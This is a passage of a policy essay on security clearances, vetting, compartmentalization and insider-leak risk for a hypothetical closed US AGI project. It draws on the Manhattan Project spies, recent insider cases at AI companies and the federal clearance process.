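# Security clearances and loyalty tests for the staff of a closed AGI project

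## What a closed AGI project is and what its staff would have to keep secret

A closed AGI project is a single state-run or state-protected effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, while keeping its methods and models secret. The United States has no publicly known project of this kind. Its most capable AI systems come from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their models and compete for the same researchers. The historical model for a closed project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (cited in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized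 AGI Project*).

The owner of such a project would have to decide whom to trust with its secrets, and how far to control their work, speech, travel and private lives. Everyone with authorized access would be an insider, someone who could leak, steal or sabotage, whether by choice, under pressure or through carelessness.

The project could take several forms, which differ mainly in who employs the staff. In a state laboratory, researchers would work for the government or its contractors at a government site. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes that the government turn the two companies into national labs under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets.

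A second form would merge the companies' work under state control, possibly without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel firms to accept national defense contracts and direct the supply of materials, services and facilities. A president who used the act to claim most of the computing power needed for advanced training would in effect ban such training everywhere else. It is contested whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

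In the mildest form, the companies stay private and the state protects them by providing secure sites, counterintelligence and help vetting staff. This counts as a closed AGI project only if the state concentrates its protection on one effort instead of guarding several rivals.

The project's form determines which rules apply to its staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, notes that government investigators can inquire much further into a person's life than a private employer can, and that lying to them can have legal consequences beyond the loss of a job. It also notes that past partnerships between the state and industry mostly concerned technologies that the government was developing, so it could set the security requirements from the start. Private companies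 have led the development of AI, so a closed project begun now would inherit researchers who took their jobs on ordinary commercial terms, and their former colleagues across the industry would already know a good part of what the project wanted to hide.

### Weights and ideas

The most valuable single object in an AI company is the file that holds its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts such files in the terabyte range and notes that copying one would be trivial for a person with unrestricted access.

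Engineers have a fairly clear idea, though, of how to lock up a file. The most detailed public plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). It would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no connection to any outside network. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed. Two people must authorize critical operations on the model. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, to keep the weights from getting out even if the other defenses fail. If the limit were one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to transfer.

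Those measures do little to protect algorithmic secrets, the training methods and research findings that a person can carry in their head. Suppose a team spends a year and a great deal of computing power testing ten ways of training a model and finds that one works. The finding may fit into a sentence. A researcher can pass it on over dinner, or change jobs and use it, without a network monitor detecting anything. The project can hardly lock such findings away from its staff, who need one another's results to do their work. Its remaining option is to choose staff carefully, limit what each of them learns, and restrict what they may say and where they may work next. Thiergart and colleagues recognize the difference in their building rules, which set requirements according to whether an organization fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the theft of research.

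It is not obvious whether losing the weights or losing a method would be worse. A thief with the weights can run the model at once, while a thief with a method still needs the chips, data and engineers to use it. But Schneier on Security points out that the most advanced models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. A good method may keep helping its new owner build one model after another.

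Secrets can also get out without an insider's help. In distillation, an outsider collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Sella Nevo, lead author of a study of weight theft by RAND, an American policy research organization, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that users cannot extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A project that sold its model to the public would therefore give part of it away, however loyal its staff. A closed project might not need to sell its model. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where the model is more valuable for speeding up the laboratory's own work than for serving customers.

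The sources disagree about how many people the strictest rules would bind. Nevo argued in 2025 that most work in AI companies needs no direct access to the full weights, so top-level security would burden only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. The 2026 draft requires every terminal on the secure network, including those in ordinary research offices, to be in a guarded "Red Zone", and nobody may enter a Red Zone unescorted without passing the highest of five tiers of staff vetting. Together, these rules would reach many researchers who never touch the weights. Nevo's argument works well for protecting the weights file but less well for protecting the ideas, because the research staff as a whole know them.

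### The five security levels

Discussions of how well an AI company can protect itself mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The RAND researchers identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and derived five security levels from them, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the group behind the draft standard. Each level protects against stronger attackers than the one before. Security Level 1 (SL1) keeps out hobbyist hackers and scattershot attacks, SL3 holds against moderately sophisticated attackers, and SL4 holds against highly sophisticated ones.

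SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of publicly known techniques and spend years on the task, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. While hacking the network, such an opponent could also recruit staff at every rank, tamper with hardware on its way to the data center, or read a building's electromagnetic emissions.

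In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimated that SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies, partly because a company has no legal authority to designate a protected government site or run counterintelligence against a foreign service. Their other reason is that each further layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while most of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company paying for it.

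These figures are expert judgment, and some of the experts have a stake in them. Several of the people who wrote the agenda work at Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and governments and has disclosed that it may profit if the recommendations are adopted. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind. The estimate is also later than the goal of the SL5 Task Force, the group that produced the draft standard. The task force wants AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while five years from July 2026 is the middle of 2031. Part of the gap exists because the two dates measure different things. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5, with the slow work on buildings and chips already done, so that they could put it in place within six months of deciding to. It also concedes in its draft that private methods may not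 be enough and that the government may have to step in.

Either date may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5 if the present course continues. A closed project that started soon could then spend years with defenses its attackers could defeat, and its owners would have a strong reason to compensate by demanding more of the staff.

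### Where things stand in December 2026

For now, the companies protect their own secrets and run their own insider-risk programs. According to Gekker and colleagues, an ordinary commercial background check covers little beyond a person's criminal record and past employment. It will not reveal a debt that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, or contact with that service. Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers of vetting the best feasible private imitation of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough.

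President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better protection for data centers. So a company can decline, and the agencies can carry out the instruction without vetting anybody. The memorandum does not set a standard for the vetting, specify which staff it would cover or provide an appeal for a person who fails.

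The main purpose of the same memorandum is to get commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and from several suppliers. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities and has the Department of Energy work on national security uses of AI through a program called the Genesis Mission, which might look like the beginnings of a state laboratory. But the memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and its preference for several suppliers is close to the opposite of a plan to concentrate the work in one place. The executive order on AI that Trump signed in the same month points the same way. Tech Policy Press reports that its text rules out any mandatory government license or advance clearance for AI models.

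On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the opening of a new era. The new term can mislead, because the order does not start a project to build anything.

On the same day, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers cover how models behave and who checks the controls on them, but not staff vetting or secrecy. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump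 called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as self-regulation by the industry, with a vague mention of future laws that keeps a tougher regime possible. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

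Predictions of a state takeover and calls for one have grown louder. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning fellow executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026). On October 30, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argued for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the ground that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. As of early December, the US government had announced no plan for a single project.

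### The instruments, and how to judge them

A regime for the staff of a closed project would draw on a fairly short list of instruments, most of them older than AI:

- Vetting: investigators look into a person's past, finances and foreign contacts before the project grants access. A security clearance is a government's formal finding that the person may receive classified information.
- Continuous vetting: automated and repeated checks on people who already have access.
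- Compartmentalization: managers divide the project so that each group knows only its own part. The rule behind it is "need to know", under which even a cleared person sees only what their own task requires.
- Loyalty tests: officials judge a person's allegiance from beliefs, associations or statements. This is different from judging whether someone is a security risk, since a perfectly loyal person may still give secrets away because of debt, blackmail or carelessness.
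- Speech limits: staff sign secrecy agreements, and some must submit writing and talks to an official before release, a duty known as prepublication review.
- Travel limits: staff report trips abroad in advance or ask permission for them.
- Surveillance: the project watches what staff do on its systems and, in harsher versions, whom they meet and what they say in private.

Proposals for such a regime differ in how many of these instruments they combine and how many people they cover. Each instrument should be judged on whether it reduces leaks, treats people fairly, and lets the project recruit and keep the researchers it needs. Its effect on leaks of weights can differ from its effect on leaks of ideas. Fair treatment includes telling people who lose access the reason and letting them contest it. Retention also affects leaks, because a researcher who resigns over the terms takes the project's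 methods to the next employer.

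## How much damage insiders do: the argument from leaks

The case for controlling the staff of a closed project is mostly an argument about leaks. It has four premises:

1. The project's secrets would give a rival a large gain.
2. Insiders are a main route by which those secrets would escape.
3. Controls on staff can close much of that route.
4. No cheaper measure does as well.

The argument needs all four premises. A rival without enough chips may gain little from a stolen training method, whoever brings it, and insiders may be the main danger yet still pass every test the project sets. Whether controls work, and whether something cheaper would work as well, depends on the instrument, since compartmentalization might succeed where a loyalty test fails. The first two premises concern the leaks themselves, and the fullest evidence on them comes from the Manhattan Project, because decoded Soviet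 cables, confessions and archives show fairly well who passed which secrets to the Soviets.

### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs gave away the most. He was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. MI5, the British security service, knew that the German consul in Bristol had reported him as a communist in 1934, but gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazi government. When the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs for the British bomb project in 1941, officials first told Peierls to tell Fuchs as little as possible. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be no use to him on those terms, and the officials gave way. In late 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a group of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance that its people could be trusted.

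By then Fuchs had been working for Soviet intelligence for two years. He first passed on his own calculations on separating uranium isotopes. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, he worked on implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In June 1945 he handed a courier, Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb with its dimensions. After returning to Britain, he kept spying until 1949. He spied out of communist conviction and took almost no money. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949 while working through wartime Soviet cables, in a program now known as Venona. Prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing the codebreaking, so their case rested on the confession he made to an MI5 interrogator in January 1950. He served nine years of a 14-year sentence.

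Theodore Hall was 18 and just out of Harvard when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, so investigators had very little past to look into. On leave in New York that October, he and a college friend went looking for a Soviet contact on their own initiative and found one. Hall passed on information about implosion, which gave Moscow a second source to compare with Fuchs. He later said he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb. Codebreakers eventually read a Soviet cable from November 1944 that gave his real name, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Without a confession, the government had no case it could bring in open court, and it never charged him. The public learned his name when the United States released the cables in the mid-1990s.

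David Greenglass was an Army machinist with no scientific training. He had belonged to the Young Communist League and kept this out of his security paperwork. In November 1944 his wife brought him a request for information from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of Soviet sources. Greenglass shared Rosenberg's politics and also took $500 from Gold, the courier who served Fuchs. In return he supplied names of Los Alamos staff and rough sketches of the molds for the explosive lenses that shape the blast in an implosion bomb. Physicists have mostly thought the sketches crude and worth little compared with what Fuchs had supplied. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold in May 1950, and Gold's confession led it to Greenglass in June. Greenglass testified against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953, and served about nine and a half years in prison.

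George Koval was a trained Soviet agent. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, studied chemistry in Moscow and joined military intelligence, which sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army drafted him under his own name, gave him technical training and sent him to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its checks missed the eight years he had spent in the Soviet Union. As a radiation safety officer, he could go almost anywhere on the site. In 1945 he moved to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the initiator, the small neutron source that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. He reported on both sites. The FBI discovered that he had been a spy only after he returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, and it kept the case quiet. The case became widely known in 2007, when President Putin named Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation.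 The Russian military newspaper said that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb followed Koval's recipe, but this claim should be treated with some caution because it was made while the state was honoring him.

The project's security officers caught none of these four during the war. They did better with Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory. Army agents watched him meet a Soviet intelligence officer in April 1944, and the Army called him up and posted him to Canada. Agents secretly searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of classified notes. No prosecutor ever charged him with espionage. The list of spies is probably still incomplete, since historians identified another Soviet source at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

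More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, so spies were a tiny fraction of the staff. One or two in the right place were enough to give away the design of the plutonium bomb. This supports the claim that insiders are a main route for leaks, at least in a project with no computer network to break into.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The device was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, as Yulii Khariton, who had led the Soviet design laboratory, confirmed in the early 1990s.

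In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the US Congress estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated the saving at one to two years and judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. In September 1951 the Soviets tested their own design, which was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful. That date fits Holloway's range, but it is an imperfect check, because the program gave the copy priority and might otherwise have finished its own design sooner.

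The main argument for a lower estimate is that the Soviet program was short of uranium. The Soviet Union had very little at the end of the war, and its first reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948. Even a complete drawing of the bomb would not have sped up uranium mining. Khariton recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, credited about 100 tons of uranium compounds seized in Germany with saving roughly a year. Many estimates of the time saved by spying are only a little higher. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the work, also distrusted the intelligence. He let few people see it and had scientists repeat much of the work to check it.

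On the other hand, Kurchatov was reading reports from Britain as early as 1943 and valued them very highly. He learned from them that plutonium was worth pursuing and which methods of separating uranium seemed promising. The time this saved is hard to estimate because the mistakes the program avoided left no records. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate. That is a long time for a crash program that took four years from August 1945 to its first test, though the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the spies.

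Chips play much the same role in AI as uranium does in nuclear weapons. A stolen training method is useless without chips, but it can also let a rival do more with the chips it has. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. A rival two years behind that steals the current methods then gains as much as if it had nine times as many chips. Because the theft multiplies the computing power a rival already has, it helps a state with many chips far more than a state with few.

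Nothing a spy could steal in 1945 was really comparable to model weights, because whoever steals the weights has the finished product. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to help develop the next one. So the first premise is more plausible for AI than for the bomb if the rival already has chips and the model is good enough to speed up research. The size of the gain is still a guess, because no publicly known theft from an AI company has given a rival state a measurable lead.

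### Insiders at AI companies

The clearest AI case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than a thousand files over about a year, beginning in May 2022, covering Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. He got the material past Google's controls by copying the files' contents into a notes program on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. Meanwhile he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. A colleague once scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

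Google discovered the extent of the copying only in December 2023, after Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but not that a government received or used anything. The evidence against Ding included his application to a Chinese state talent program. The case supports the second premise better than the first. One employee with ordinary access took a great deal over about a year without his employer noticing, but the public record does not establish that China's AI effort gained much. His motive also seems closer to business ambition than to the convictions of Fuchs or Hall.

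Some insiders are impostors from the start. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the securities filing that Anthropic made before it listed its shares in November 2026. The company says it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. It also warns that states and competitors could pressure staff after they are hired. The quoted passage does not give the number of such applicants or indicate that any got a job.

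The best-known applicants of this kind are North Koreans who apply for remote work with stolen American identities. American prosecutors said in June 2025 that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. KnowBe4, which trains office workers in security, hired one for its AI team in 2024. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and he started loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived. The company's monitoring detected this, and KnowBe4 said it lost no data. Most of these workers seem to want salaries for the North Korean state more than secrets, though an impostor who wanted secrets could use the same method. A closed project could stop most of them fairly easily by meeting recruits in person and verifying their identities, without looking into anyone's opinions.

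In an older case, a state recruited people who already worked at an American technology company. The US Department of Justice charged two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with obtaining dissidents' and critics' private data for the Saudi government. According to the complaint, Saudi officials and an intermediary won the two men over between November 2014 and May 2015. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before investigators could arrest him, and a jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Saudi Arabia wanted information about people, which the two men could supply without access to anything as closely guarded as a model's weights.

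### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

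On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he planted the recorder. He has pleaded not guilty. The complaint is largely circumstantial. Cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports further allegations. Before September 28, Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. In the last week of September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. On October 5, after OpenAI had found the device, he allegedly went into the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder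 in his bag, which was in another room.

It is much less clear whom the recordings were for, if he made them. Prosecutors allege that he was frequently in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. That person tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). According to a court filing, he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, CBS News reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They say, too, that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings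 allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

Alfozan is charged with a single count of secretly recording conversations, not with espionage. He faces up to five years in prison, and his trial is set for January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. OpenAI has said that it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. In a motion, his lawyers say that prosecutors have conceded finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, and none that he acted as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense had no basis for treating the investigation as finished.

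A magistrate judge granted him $1 million bail on November 24, on the condition that he wear an electronic monitor and stay in Northern California. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government. Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

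As of early December 2026, the recorder's existence is established and Alfozan's involvement is alleged. Prosecutors have not brought charges based on the theory that the Saudi government was behind it. The case is decent evidence that someone with an employee's access could get a microphone into one of the company's most sensitive rooms, but it is not yet evidence that a rival gained anything.

The case also prompted former employees to describe how much an ordinary employee could see. Five people told AsiaOne that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They said most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder once gave some protection, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says that it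 keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. One of the five agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. In August, before anyone found the recorder, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter.

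If the former employees are right, far more people could have leaked a given method than needed to know it. This makes insiders a more serious danger, but it also gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise, that no cheaper measure does as well. An employer that restricts access to a repository reduces what any disloyal, careless or frightened employee can take, without having to identify those employees. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded to the case by calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

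### Objections to the first two premises

Much of what a closed project wants to hide may get out without anyone betraying it. Some of it leaves when employees change jobs. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employers then have to argue over what is a company secret and what is the employee's own skill. Apple, for example, has sued OpenAI and former Apple employees over trade secrets. OpenAI answers that Apple has not shown that they stole any confidential information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*.

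Rivals also find things out for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published its own method. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would be another leak without a spy. Publication mattered in the atomic case too. In August 1945 the US government issued the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made its materials, and the Soviet Union translated it into Russian.

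Defenders of staff controls can reply that a closed project would stop publishing and could restrict where people work after they leave. Quantitative trading firms show that this is possible to some degree. Their best ideas can be short enough to explain in a conversation, and many firms protect them with strict secrecy and by paying departing staff to stay out of the industry for a time. This reply is fair, but it supports limits on speech and employment, not a search for spies. A researcher who leaves for a competitor may be loyal to the country and would pass a loyalty test. The objection is also much weaker for model weights, because a rival can't rediscover them through insight and would have to pay for the computing power to train an equally good model.

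A second objection is that AI secrets do not stay valuable for long. If a model is out of date within months, a rival that takes a year to plan a theft and use what it stole may have matched the model by then. The atomic spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and few AI companies can count on a lead that long.

A short lead makes a single theft less valuable, but it does less to reduce the value of an insider who stays in place and passes on each new result, as Fuchs did for eight years. A short lead also lowers the standard that a control has to meet. If a method is worth having for six months, a rule that delays the leak by three months preserves half of the method's useful life. A few months may matter a great deal at certain points, above all when a project has a model that can automate AI research and its rivals do not. The objection is strongest against permanent, uniform secrecy.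 A project that took it seriously would guard its newest results closely and release people from their obligations as the results aged.

The most worrying objection for the owners of a closed project is that hackers may take the secrets from outside. The atomic cases cannot settle this, because no spy in 1945 could steal secrets by hacking, as people can now. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, as The New York Times reported the following year. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached SL3, so none was likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone a leading state. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts in 2026 to rank what would most improve AI security, personnel vetting was not among the top ten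 priorities. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, hardware that protects models and data while they are in use came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth.

That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, since several of the measures also guard against insiders. For example, hardware that keeps the weights encrypted during use also stops an engineer with access to the machine from reading them. Attackers can also combine outside and inside attacks. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection, and journalists have reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get it inside. Attackers depend more on help from a project's staff when its network is better isolated.

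Controls on staff therefore achieve more when the other defenses are strong. Suppose that insiders have a 20% chance of getting a particular secret out and that hackers, independently, have an 80% chance. The secret then escapes 84% of the time, and halving the insider risk lowers this only to 82%. If engineers first cut the hackers' chance to 20%, the secret escapes 36% of the time, and halving the insider risk lowers this to 28%. These figures are invented, but as long as the two risks are independent, the same reduction in insider risk helps more when hackers are less likely to succeed. Strict demands on staff would protect a closed project least in the years before its network was secure.

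## Vetting: how a clearance is decided and how well it predicts

Vetting is the first control that new staff go through, and the United States already runs a very large system for it. The two main levels of security clearance are Secret, for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, if the damage could be exceptionally grave. A state-run AGI project would probably use this system as it stands, and a state-protected one would probably borrow parts of it.

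According to Gekker and colleagues, a clearance investigation, unlike an ordinary background check, covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and mental health treatment. But a clearance does not by itself give its holder access to any particular information, because the need-to-know rule still applies. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, therefore keeps separate counts of people who have access and people who are eligible but don't have it.

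### From sponsorship to decision

A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor an applicant for a job that requires a clearance. For intelligence jobs, the process begins only after a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. It is more than 100 pages long and asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and trouble with the police. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. The government has begun to replace the form with a simpler one, but by the end of June 2026 it had collected only a few hundred of the new forms.

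Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and makes 85% of the federal government's national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination.

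Finally, an official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides. The adjudicator follows the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also called Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch. The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that reduce it.

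Most of the guidelines are used to judge whether someone is a security risk, and only a few concern loyalty. The directive states that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators", such as support for sabotage or terrorism.

The adjudicator must apply the "whole-person concept" and weigh all the reliable information about someone, favorable and unfavorable. They consider nine factors, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, their motive, whether they have changed, and whether anyone could use the matter to put pressure on them. An applicant might, for example, have a mother in Shanghai and $60,000 of debt from a failed startup. The mother would raise a concern about foreign influence, and the debt would raise one about finances. A repayment plan would help with the debt. To assess the concern about foreign influence,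 the adjudicator would consider how close the applicant is to his or her mother, what she does for a living, and how actively China's intelligence services target Americans with access to secrets.

Two adjudicators could reasonably disagree about this applicant. Under the directive, any doubt "shall be resolved in favor of the national security", so such cases go against the applicant. One serious concern can be enough for a refusal. The directive bars adjudicators from holding counseling alone against someone or discriminating by national origin, though relatives abroad still count under foreign influence.

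### Waiting times and continuous vetting

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. Intelligence agencies tell their own recruits to expect 9 to 12 months. If an AI model loses most of its lead within months, a secret could stop being useful before a new researcher is cleared to learn it.

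The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. It shows that from April to June 2026, DCSA's investigations averaged 82 days at the Top Secret level and 57 at the Secret level, not including the time taken to reach a decision. These averages are not comparable with most older ones, because the report counts every case for the first time, while the government used to report only the fastest 90%. Official figures also deserve some caution. For the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations in that quarter, the report gives 67 days, but its supplement, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), gives 60. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found inaccurate or incomplete statistics in the 2024 data, some of them due to a calculation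 error at DCSA.

About 80% of the workers the government vets start before their investigations are finished, on a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. This estimate includes people who never handle classified information, and only about half of the agencies supplied data. An AI project in a race would be under strong pressure to do the same, and its newest researchers might then learn valuable methods before their investigations were finished.

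The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five years or so. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favor of continuous vetting. Computers now check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's time in the job and raise an alert when something turns up. The system covers about 984,000 contractor employees, who make up roughly a quarter of DCSA's enrollment.

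An alert helps only if someone investigates it, but the number of alerts waiting for an investigation tripled between April and June 2026, from 9,000 to 27,000. The council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", because delays in improving continuous vetting limit what it can do. Contractors complain that DCSA gives them no dependable timetable for resolving alerts. Delays in resolving alerts let a real spy keep working and prevent an innocent employee from moving to a new program.

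DCSA hopes that AI will speed up vetting. An official there described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The agency also needs better computers, but GAO has found that the agency lacks a reliable schedule for its new vetting system, which it aims to finish in fiscal year 2027.

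### The base-rate problem

Spies are hard to find through vetting mainly because they are very rare, so even a good test flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. Faster checks would not change this. The polygraph is the clearest example of the problem. An examiner asks questions while the machine records heart rate and other bodily responses, then infers from these whether the person is lying.

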